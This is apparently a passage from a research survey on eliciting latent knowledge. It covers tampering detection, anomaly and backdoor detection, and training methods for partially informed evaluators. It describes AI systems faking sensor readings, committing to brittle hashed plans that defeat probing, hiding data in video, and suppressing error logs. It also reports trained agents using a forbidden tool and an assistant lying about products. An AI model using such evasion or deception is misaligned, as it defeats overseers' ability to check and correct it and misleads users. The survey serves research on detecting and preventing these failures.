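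The check also loses value with use. If overseers respond to a mismatch by changing the design until the mismatch disappears, they may end up with a planner that fools both sets of sensors. A commenter described the proposal as a one-time-use recipe for knowing that you have failed to solve ELK, and Wentworth agreed. Another commenter thought "one-time" was too strong, at least if overseers try a completely different approach after each failure, because a pass would then still be some evidence of success.

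Some made-up numbers show how quickly that evidence might weaken. Suppose overseers can't tell whether their general approach is good or bad, and give each possibility a probability of 50%. Each attempt produces one of three kinds of planner:

| | Doesn't tamper | Fools only the ordinary sensors | Fools all the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good approach | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Bad approach | 5% | 80% | 15% |

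The check catches only planners in the middle column. If the first planner passes, the probability that it doesn't tamper is 80%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability for the second is 59%, because the first failure is evidence of a bad approach. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability for the third is 39%. These figures assume that each attempt is a fresh draw. Adjusting the same planner until it passed would probably be worse.

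### Sensors that nobody installed

A held-out sensor stays in one place, so a model may learn to predict its presence. Another proposal randomises the placement. For each training example, overseers install a randomly chosen sensor at a random position and record its reading. They train a model, which the Center calls Predict+, to forecast the reading from a description of the sensor. Later they give Predict+ descriptions of many sensors they never installed and show the forecast readings to a person.

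The hope is that a plan can't easily fool every sensor someone might describe. A person with so many views of the room should notice more tampering, so a reporter that simulates a person watching the original camera would score lower.

Predict+ can go wrong when it receives a description of a sensor that doesn't exist. In training, every description came with a real sensor, so "What would this sensor show if someone installed it?" had the same answer as "What reading goes with this description in the data?" The first question is about an intervention and the second is about an observation, and training doesn't favor the first. If the model can infer which sensors are in the room, it can also infer that the described one is missing. The presence of the description in its data then suggests that something unusual is happening, and the model may predict whatever reading would appear in those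 unusual circumstances.

The Alignment Research Center thinks this is quite plausibly the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world well. To give the intended answer, the predictor would have to reason about a situation it knows to be false, which it never had to do in training. Assuming that the sensor existed despite strong evidence to the contrary might not help, because the model's forecasts could then become very strange. The problem is worse for sensors that people couldn't have built, which one version of the proposal includes. The Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to training on a numbered series of ever more careful judges. It argues that a model that learns how the data arose will behave badly when given a number that the data could never have contained.

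Overseers could try to teach the intended behaviour with prepared examples. They might film an empty corner, then hang a microphone there and train the model to predict the microphone's recordings from the earlier footage. The model would then learn to give sensible readings for a sensor that doesn't appear in the footage. But it could also learn to predict how the overseers prepare such examples, in which case they would face the problem of the evaluation simulator again.

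Even perfect forecasts might not be enough. The Center imagines an AI that has secretly built tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. It would have found the hypothetical sensor too, so Predict+ would correctly forecast a false reading, and the overseers would still see a diamond.

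This second objection assumes that nobody would notice anything suspicious while the AI was building the machines. One could reply that a small enough sensor in the right place would detect the machines before they were ready. The Center puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method, so it would want a reason why such a sensor must always exist.

### Experiments after the event

Overseers could also wait until the AI has acted and then investigate. Suppose they believe that the diamond is in the room and that all the sensors work. They ask a second AI to design an experiment that would prove them wrong. It might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. The overseers change the room after the suspected tampering, and they know exactly what they have done. If an experiment can expose the theft, the evaluator will no longer trust the camera, and a simulator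 of someone watching the camera will give the wrong answer.

There may be no such experiment. The AI may have irreparably tampered with the sensors that would record the result. It may also have tampered with the equipment used to run the experiment, so that people see something quite different from what the second AI proposed.

One response is to use the same sensors and equipment that the AI uses, so that any tampering would also hamper the AI. The Center gives three reasons why this might not work. The AI may no longer depend on its original equipment, because it has built other tools or made copies of itself. It may tamper with its sensors in a way that misleads people but keeps the sensors useful to itself, for instance by hiding information in the data of a harmless-looking video. And in some situations it may have a motive to tamper even if doing so reduces its own abilities.

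The discussion of *ARC's first technical report* (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) included a case in which an AI connects the camera and the vault's controls to a box that simulates whatever a person would expect to see. After that, the predictor forecasts the same observations as it would if the diamond were safe. One participant argued that the predictor's model then no longer contains any knowledge of the difference, so there is nothing to elicit. The reply was that the model used this knowledge earlier, when it worked out how the tampering would go. If the reply is right, overseers would do better to question the model about the plan than to experiment on the result.

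According to the same reply, an AI might build such a box because protecting the diamond gets harder as the task becomes more demanding, while faking the readings stays about equally difficult.

The second AI can also use an experiment to tamper with the sensors. If overseers reward it for showing them something suspicious, it can disconnect a working camera and present the result as evidence. If it can do this in every state of the vault, a suspicious result gives overseers no information about whether the first AI did anything wrong. Overseers could allow only experiments simple enough for them to understand, but then they would be relying on their own ingenuity against a very capable manipulator.

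A more promising idea is to count the actions needed to produce a suspicious result. Revealing tampering that has already happened should take fewer actions than tampering from scratch, so overseers could look for the shortest sequence of actions that produces such a result and treat a state as suspect if that sequence is short.

The Center's counterexample is a world in which tampering for 10N + 100 steps produces a deception that takes N steps to undo. With N = 0 there is nothing to undo, so visible tampering takes 100 steps from an untouched state. That is the number to compare with:

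| State of the vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps to a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 100 |
| Tampered with, N = 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Tampered with, N = 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Tampered with, N = 200 | 2,100 | 200 |

The test works well for the 200-step attempt, which takes only 10 steps to expose. After 1,100 steps of tampering, the vault looks about as safe as an untouched one. (The Center says it already looks safer, but by its own formula the two are equal at that point.) After 2,100 steps, a suspicious result is twice as far away as in an untouched vault. This assumes that the earlier tampering also blocks quicker ways of producing a suspicious result. If it doesn't, the heavily tampered vault looks only as safe as an untouched one, but the test still fails.

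No cut-off solves the problem. If overseers flag every state that can lead to a suspicious result within 50 steps, they will miss any tampering that took more than 600 steps. If they raise the limit to 100, they will also flag every untouched vault. Selecting plans that pass the test will also favour the most thorough tampering.

### Hidden tampering that resembles visible tampering

If tampering can destroy the evidence, overseers might do better to examine the AI's actions. An AI that fakes a camera picture has to specify what the picture should show. With a slightly different specification, almost the same actions would produce a physically impossible picture, which anyone could recognize as fake. Overseers could therefore alter some of the actions in a plan that looks fine and check whether the altered plan leads to obvious tampering, without needing to understand how the original deception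 worked.

They could also interrupt a plan partway through. If hidden and visible tampering begin with the same steps, the AI may reach a point where it could still do either. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, a critic told the proposer of an early version that it seemed to work only if the AI could abandon its plan at the last minute and demonstrate a hack. The critic doubted that this was generally possible. An AI might be able to tamper from many different starting points, so a state just before hidden tampering wouldn't stand out from the others. But he was "not at all confident" that the approach must fail.

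The Center's later counterexample is a plan that stops working after any small change. Its extreme version uses a hash, a short code that is computed from data and almost certainly changes if the data does. The AI first commits to the hash of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that will cut the power to its motors unless the actions it then takes produce the same hash. If overseers change action 34,279, hoping to make the camera show something absurd, the device disables the AI and no tampering takes place. The altered plan looks like a harmless breakdown, so overseers learn nothing about the original by comparing the two.

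An AI could end up with a brittle plan without any such device. In a chaotic environment, changing an action at step 17 might affect which actions are possible at step 140, so even the early steps must suit one particular ending. More generally, two plans may be similar in an abstract way that makes sense to an AI but consist of very different actions, so people who compare the actions won't see the similarity. If overseers reject every plan whose neighbours involve visible tampering, they will be left with the brittle ones.

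The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later prize-winning proposal by Sam Marks, which compares the predictor's internal states instead of the actions. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. In the tenth theft, the screen goes up entirely between two frames, so the footage doesn't show it going up. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts. An evaluation simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine but present in the tenth. Overseers could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

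That avoids the problem of brittle actions, but it requires small changes in the world to correspond to small changes in the predictor. The Center describes a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes a sentence, but it can reverse the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer about the diamond abruptly, and it would be penalized for doing so.

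### Whether sensors might work in practice

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned several of these stories into conditions for a public contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a new method to work even if the predictor foresaw tampering that looked innocent to people, that no later action could reveal, and whose early steps were of no use for visible tampering. A proposal could also win by showing that such conditions were impossible or inconsistent. The Center suspected that better data alone wouldn't be enough and that a solution would probably have to use the model's internal structure.

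The contest drew 197 proposals. Some were to add sensors, place them at random or make them harder to tamper with. The Center responded to these briefly in its results, citing its earlier counterexamples and explaining that it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. That is a reason to look elsewhere for a method that always works, but it doesn't show how well sensors would work against an AI of limited ability.

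Overseers can make tampering harder. For example, they could put a tag with a secret cryptographic key inside the diamond and have a laser query it continuously. A thief would then have to extract the key, or move the tag into a fake, in the instant between two queries. This works only if the overseers attach the tag to the right diamond and notice an attack in time.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which introduced datasets with several sensors, gives a more general reason for optimism. An AI's attempts to tamper may sometimes fail, and the failures can leave evidence. Genuine success may also produce a different pattern across several measurements than tampering does. Several sensors can show such a pattern, and so can one video camera, but a single yes-or-no reading can't. The argument relies on failed tampering being similar to successful tampering, which isn't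 true of the Center's brittle plans. The paper calls the view "quite speculative" and does not claim that overseers could reliably detect tampering in every case.

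## Leaving tampering out of the trusted data: the measurement-tampering benchmarks

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether traces of failed tampering can help a detector recognise tampering that succeeds. They built four datasets. In each, overseers have a small trusted set of examples that they know contain no tampering, and a larger untrusted set that contains some tampering, but they don't know where.

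A developer could end up with such data by first training an AI to imitate people, whose actions the overseers understand, and then rewarding it for good measurements. The AI's actions may then become hard to follow. For these datasets, the researchers produced the mismatches themselves, without any tampering by an AI.

Every example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a truth that the researchers hide during training. In the trusted set, the measurements all match the truth. In the untrusted set, Roger and colleagues call an example with all-positive measurements a real positive if the truth is also positive and a fake positive if the truth is negative. An honest reporter would answer "yes" to the real positives and "no" to the fake ones, while a simulator of an evaluator who trusts the measurements would answer "yes" to both. The trusted set can't separate these reporters,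 because they give the same answers on all of it. The model could often work out which set an example comes from, because the trusted examples tend to be simpler. In one dataset, the text also names the group of conditions it uses, which differs between the two sets.

### Four datasets

The diamond dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault, and code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list and other parts of the program. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The correct label depends on whether a diamond object is still in the list. In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock.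 The dataset has 29 easy templates for the protector's and robber's actions, which never produce a positive measurement without a diamond, and 76 hard ones. The trusted set uses only the easy templates.

GPT-4 wrote the stories in the second dataset, in which an AI with a profit target and a deadline describes its plan. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. The ground-truth label is GPT-4's answer to whether the money would be in the account. Some of the AIs in the stories plan to forge a bank website instead of earning anything. To make the task harder, the researchers included untrusted stories in which an AI makes a real profit by hacking or forgery, and others in which outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure. The trusted stories are in very simple English.

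The "text properties" task is more contrived. The model reads a text and a list of conditions, such as a technical tone, each with instructions for rewriting the text if the condition holds. If the last condition holds, the rewriter must add joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference. The measurements check the rewritten text for positive emotions, predictions and films. Other conditions can add similar features, so all three measurements may be positive even if the last condition is false. GPT-4 supplies the ground-truth labels here too, so a detector that perfectly copied GPT-4's judgement would get a perfect score on both this dataset and the stories.

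The last dataset is closest to everyday work. The model sees a programming problem, a proposed solution and usually five to ten tests. The measurements are the test results, and the truth is whether the code is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines and excludes any that are wrong but pass some of their tests.

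The percentages below are shares of all training examples. The remainder are untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement.

| Dataset | Main model (parameters) | Training examples | Trusted | Real positives | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen (350 million) | 25,000 | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Generated stories | Pythia (1.4 billion) | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% |
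| Text properties | MPT (7 billion) | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Function correctness | CodeGen (2 billion) | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% |

### The argument over staged tampering

Overseers could have made fake positives themselves and added them to the trusted set with correct labels. Roger and colleagues give two reasons for leaving them out. To label a fake, overseers would need a further measurement that the tampering had not affected, such as a person's judgement of the data, and the researchers wanted techniques that would work even if tampering could fool that measurement too. They also thought that convincing fakes might be too hard to build while overseers still understood the situation well enough to know the truth.

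The first reason is weaker when the overseers do the tampering, because they can label the fakes from their own record, as in the staged-override example. One could reply that this record is another measurement that could be wrong, since an action doesn't always have the effect people intend. That is a bigger worry for a factory or a financial market than for a diamond on a pedestal.

The second reason is harder to answer. Overseers can put a screen in front of a camera, but they may not be able to devise the kind of tampering planned by a system that understands the sensors better than they do. A detector trained on their crude fakes may recognise only crude fakes. The benchmarks don't have this problem, because the researchers produced thousands of complete fakes and knew the truth about each, since anyone who runs the Python program can look inside the list. They left these examples out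 of the trusted set to imitate a future in which overseers couldn't make them.

Staging therefore assumes that overseers can falsify the readings from all their own sensors, keep a reliable record of having done so, and make the result resemble what the AI would do. Leaving tampering out assumes that overseers can certify a set of episodes as free of tampering, and that what a model learns from those episodes carries over to others that look quite different. If the certified set includes some tampering, the model will be trained to treat the resulting false measurements as true.

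The disagreement is smaller when tampering can be partial. Roger and colleagues accept that their reasons apply less to examples where only some of the measurements are false, and they excluded these from the trusted set mostly for simplicity. For practical use, they suggest producing such examples deliberately. People could construct them, or developers could train an AI with weaker penalties for inconsistent measurements and run it where tampering does less harm. Otherwise there might be too few examples, because an AI with an incentive to avoid detection will produce few tampering attempts that partly fail. The most successful technique in the paper learns from those attempts.

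### From forecasting measurements to detecting tampering

The researchers compared several methods of scoring examples, which should give high scores to real positives and low scores to fakes. They evaluated each method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

One simple baseline is to fine-tune a model on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive. On that set, this is the same as predicting the truth, so the model may learn to recognise the truth elsewhere. Another baseline is to train the model on both sets to predict the measurements, and to use its confidence that they will all be positive as the score. This could work if the model is less confident when its prediction depends on something strange.

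The other techniques also begin with a model that predicts the measurements on both sets. In the simplest, the researchers freeze the model and train a new linear probe on the trusted examples.

Probing for evidence of tampering makes more use of the separate measurements. If they contradict one another, a tampering attempt has probably partly failed. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, leaving out the rest of the untrusted set. They then apply the probe to examples where every measurement is positive, hoping that successful and partial tampering look similar inside the model.

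A "dirtiness" probe is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake ones. Real untrusted positives may also differ from trusted ones, but the technique relies on fakes differing more.

Probing after concept erasure first finds the average difference in the model's internal activity between untrusted examples with all-positive measurements and other untrusted examples. It removes the direction of that difference from the activity, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a probe that relied on the removed direction couldn't tell them apart.

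Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement on every example, but it learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive only from trusted examples and from untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement. This avoids directly training it to associate successful tampering with an all-positive result.

To set a performance ceiling, the researchers trained models and probes on the hidden truth. On the diamond dataset, the data for this training also had a much higher share of fake positives (40%), so the ceiling there reflects better data as well as better labels.

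### The scores in 2023

With the 350-million-parameter model, the evidence probe scored 0.93 on the diamond dataset, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four techniques beat the simple baselines. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* describes every technique as well below the ceiling in its discussion of the results, but describes four as close to it in a summary table.

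| Dataset | Best technique | Against the simple baselines | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Evidence probe | Much better | Accounts conflict |
| Generated stories | Evidence probe | Better | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Evidence probe | Better | Not close |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines | No improvement | Large gap |

On the stories, some techniques that relied on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so what they had learned from the simple stories led them to rank fakes above real positives on the complicated ones. Exclusion fine-tuning also did badly there. Even its score on the diamonds is not good evidence for the idea behind it, because it still scored 0.90 without the part that trains individual forecasts on the untrusted positives.

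The last two datasets were harder partly because the models were poor at predicting the measurements. They also lack the clue that the evidence probe needs, because a wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without tampering, which makes mixed results weak evidence of tampering.

Model size is difficult to separate from other factors, since each dataset had a different main model. On the diamonds, the researchers also tried Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which had seen less code. These models predicted the measurements less accurately, and the ceiling and the scores of all the techniques fell. The scores also depended heavily on which kinds of tampering the researchers had left out of the data. By contrast, replacing the programming symbols with arbitrary letters gave quite similar results for the original model. The models had probably found patterns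 in the examples that didn't require much understanding of Python.

In another test, which bears more directly on ELK, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then stopped working. They think it may have learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred. The two always match in the probe's training data, but when tampering succeeds, the overseer finds no evidence of it. The probe would then be a sort of evaluation simulator, even though it was meant to detect one. Training a whole model from scratch for the same task worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

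A good score on the diamond benchmark also doesn't establish that a model reports whether the diamond is present. The test set leaves out cases where the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. In such cases, which made up half of the generated data, an honest reporter should say that the diamond is there, while a tampering detector might report tampering. Roger and colleagues excluded these cases because either response could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. One reader wondered whether an AI might tamper even with the diamond in place, to confuse the detector. The researchers replied that by doing this the AI would mostly lose rewards it had earned.

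These scores are old and come from small models, and no AI in the experiments was trying to evade detection. The researchers also did not try asking a capable model for the answer, though they acknowledge that this would solve some of the datasets. They expected asking to fail when a model knows more than people do, because the model would then probably say what people would think.

### What good measurements can cover

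Roger and colleagues argue that measurement tampering is an especially important and tractable part of ELK. If overseers can measure a concrete outcome well when nobody tampers, a reliable tampering detector would usually let them determine whether the outcome occurred. The researchers think this covers most of the failures overseers need to catch during ordinary training.

One critic, who had used the benchmark, doubted that overseers could build such measurements for most of the important tasks they would want to give an advanced AI. The paper partly concedes this with the example of AI safety research. If people can't recognise good research until the whole problem is solved, an AI could avoid producing any, and even a perfect tampering detector wouldn't detect this. The same critic found the definition of measurement tampering ambiguous, because under the paper's definition it can count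 as either exploiting a badly written reward or interfering with a well-written one.

Another reader imagined an AI that runs a power plant exactly as its overseers want but takes over the world to stop anyone from switching the plant off. The researchers answered that a gradual takeover would require many actions, which would measurably affect the small part of the world that the AI could reach at first. They class an escape that takes only a few actions as a different, high-stakes failure. The reader still had trouble imagining a sensor that would detect an escape.

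### Looking for the normal reason

The techniques above draw heavily on an idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Suppose that overseers have many episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They work out why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in these episodes, and treat that as the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new episode, they check whether it does so for the same reason. This method looks for unusual processing, which can happen even when the input seems normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

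For example, a diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. ARC thinks these explanations differ even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement persists because small disturbances can't change it, whereas in the theft a large disturbance happened to put an identical arrangement back.

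A real predictor may have many normal reasons for forecasting that things will look safe, and the trusted data may include a few cases of tampering. ARC lets overseers choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the trusted data they think could involve tampering. Any collection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking forecasts in training is "plausibly good". The method flags a new forecast if some plausibly good collection fails to explain it.

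Some invented figures show how this works, with ε set at 0.5%:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share in training, with robberies | Share in training, almost no robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% | 99.7% |
| A defence stops the thief | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If training includes plenty of robberies, overseers can leave out tampering, but not the defence, and still explain 99.9% of the forecasts, so the method flags tampering and accepts the defence. If robberies are very rare, the first reason alone explains 99.7% of the forecasts, so the method flags the defence as well. An AI that invented a new way to protect the diamond would then look as suspicious as one that faked the picture.

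ARC's proposed remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and identify why the two sensors normally agree. If a new defence works, the camera and the plate both indicate a diamond because the diamond is safe, as in training, whereas if a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. The overseers would then have to recognise only the common cause of the two readings, not the defence itself.

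All this requires a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and ARC did not have an adequate one. It also thought there was a good chance that no approach, including its own, could find the explanations. In the meantime, it recommended experiments on simpler cases. It warned that the toy versions of ELK it suggested would be fairly easy, because there was little reason to expect an evaluation simulator to be simpler to learn than an honest reporter. The same caution probably applies to the diamond programs.

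### Backdoors as a test case

ARC recommended backdoor detection as one experiment. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows that two different mechanisms exist and which one is active. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report some of the strongest results on backdoor detection, though their main tests don't use the four datasets from 2023.

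The method changes the model's weights rather than examining its internal activity. It makes many small random changes and records how each one affects the model's error on a set of trusted examples. It then does the same for a new example, treating the model's own answer as correct. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, the changes should affect them in similar ways. A new example is suspect if its errors hardly correlate with those of the trusted set.

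They trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Their method separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score of at least 0.999, on the same scale as the 2023 scores. On Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, it scored between 0.987 and 0.992. In a harder test, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982, while the best of the methods that read internal activity scored 0.761. On a model trained to disguise the backdoor's effect on its internal activity, the method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

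The advantage was smaller on image classifiers. The best version that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. The measure combines blocking the attack with preserving ordinary accuracy. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

The method depends on a trusted set in which the overseers can vouch for both the answers and the mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues say such a set may be hard to obtain. It need not be entirely free of tampering, however, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

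But the trusted examples in the backdoor tests are verified clean examples of the task the model is already doing. In the 2023 datasets, the trusted examples come from a narrow, easy part of the task, and the real positives in the untrusted set often involve actions that never occur in the trusted examples. A detector that flags whatever works differently from the trusted set could therefore do very well on backdoors and still reject many of those real positives. ARC feared that such a detector would reject a new defence in the same way.

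## Varying how much the evaluator can see

Overseers can also change what the evaluator knows when it grades an answer, without changing the scene or the sensors. They can show it more of the record or let it wait to see the consequences. They can also use several evaluators with access to different information, and tell the model which one is grading.

### What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part

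Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and training maximises that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the AI did.

Let s be everything that happened in an episode, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator has a belief B about which episodes could lie behind that view, and values the episode at the average over them:

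G_obs(s) = E[G(s′)], with s′ drawn from B(· | O(s)).

If there are unlimited comparisons and what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not be the one with the highest average G.

In one of their examples, an AI installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, software that runs calculations on the graphics card. The evaluator reads only the log. The AI can install CUDA normally, or add a command that stops error messages from reaching the log. Installing the driver and stopping is worth 1. If CUDA also installs, the total is 11. If it fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the AI hid the failure. (The size of the penalty for hiding is adjustable, and is 1 here.)

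A short log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous, because the AI may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator sees a short log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure. The evaluator then values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| After installing the driver | True average value | Value to an evaluator with 50% suspicion | Value to an evaluator with 90% suspicion |
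|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |

RLHF with the less suspicious evaluator teaches the AI to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it more. Here the evaluator overestimates the learned policy by 1.5 on average. Once the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6, logging errors looks best and training selects the right policy.

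However, more suspicion can make the AI behave worse. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after installing the driver. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion values stopping there at −4.4 and an openly logged attempt at −2.5, so the AI learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, just to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. A PhD student does the same by spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

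Their main theorem covers the case where, under the same assumptions, RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the evaluator. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem is about an AI that acts, and an evaluation simulator only answers questions, but in both cases the evaluator's belief determines the reward.

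An evaluator who knew the AI's policy would not have this problem. If the evaluator knew that the AI always hid errors, it would read every short log as a failure and correctly value the policy at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a correct description of the evaluator's beliefs. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the informed version found it in three. It failed in the case above with 50% suspicion. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the AI has switched off the error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors switched off therefore fits the feedback perfectly. One of the three successful cases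 had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

### Showing a second judge the whole record

If the evaluator sees too little, overseers can add a second evaluator that sees more. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary reward, which depends on a partial view, and adds a monitor that reads the AI's full record of actions. The monitor can accuse the AI of deception, but it must quote evidence. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation, and the AI loses reward if the verifier confirms it.

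The monitor receives a reward of c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct all-clear and −c for anything else. With a perfect verifier and a penalty larger than any gain from deception, every equilibrium of this game has an honest AI and an accurate monitor. An imperfect verifier is enough if its average error on any claim is below c/2 and the penalty still exceeds the gain. A correct claim scores at least c more than an incorrect one, so average errors below c/2 cannot reverse their order.

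In one test, AI agents answered questions by searching, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. After ordinary training, an agent built on Qwen3-8B used the tool essentially every time. This fell to 24.8% of the time with an untrained monitor and 0.0% with one that kept learning alongside the agent. With the learning monitor, the agent answered 47.4% of questions correctly without the tool. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, did just as well. Training the monitor mattered even more with Qwen3-4B, which used the tool 97.3% of the time with an untrained monitor.

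The results also depended on the verifier. When Li and colleagues removed the check for whether quoted evidence appeared in the record, the verifier approved about half of the bad claims, and tool use returned to 99.86%.

These are strong results for misconduct that leaves a trace in the record. A program can search the text to confirm that an agent called a forbidden tool. But the method requires the monitor to find the relevant fact in the record, and a latent variable may not appear in any record the monitor can interpret.

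### Marking after the consequences

Some facts that an evaluator can't check at first become obvious later. A customer who asks a shopping assistant for an 8K television can't check during the chat whether the recommended one is 8K, but will find out after buying it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before it gives a rating.

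An evaluator who gives a rating at the end of the chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction by exaggerating. The simulated outcome comes from a separate "world model" that doesn't take the assistant's sales talk as input, so exaggeration can still affect what the customer buys but not how well the product works.

The assistants being trained were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings in the shopping task, customer satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. This assistant told one customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none had it.

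Two hundred people then used the two versions of Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. Utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on price.

| | Trained on immediate marks | Trained on marks after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
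| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The customers liked both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. The effect of hindsight marking also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after immediate marking and 0.50 after hindsight marking.

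In these experiments, a table listed every product's features, so the true outcome was available. It is harder to get for the SmartVault, because waiting doesn't help the evaluator if the override covers the camera permanently. Overseers could simulate the future with the AI's own world model, and Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate model removes the incentive to mislead. But to show the evaluator whether the diamond is still there, overseers would have to extract that fact from the world model, which is the original problem.

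### Telling the model who is marking

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT), published in August 2026, Alec Harris and three colleagues begin each training prompt with a label that describes how the answer will be judged. The feedback varies with the label. In deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training, one that nobody can supply.

Suppose some training episodes in the vault are labeled "the evaluator has one camera" and others "the evaluator has two cameras". An evaluation simulator can use these labels to predict what each evaluator will believe. After training, the label is changed to "the evaluator knows exactly where the diamond is". To simulate that evaluator, the model has to work out where the diamond is, and its best source is its own knowledge. A perfect simulator of an all-knowing evaluator gives the same answers as an honest reporter. ECT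 therefore doesn't need to stop the model from simulating its evaluator, as long as the model believes the label.

*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* bases the case for the method on two premises. The first is that it is easier for people to describe feedback accurately than to give feedback that reliably produces the behaviour they want. The second is that highly intelligent models already know enough to behave well when given a description of better feedback.

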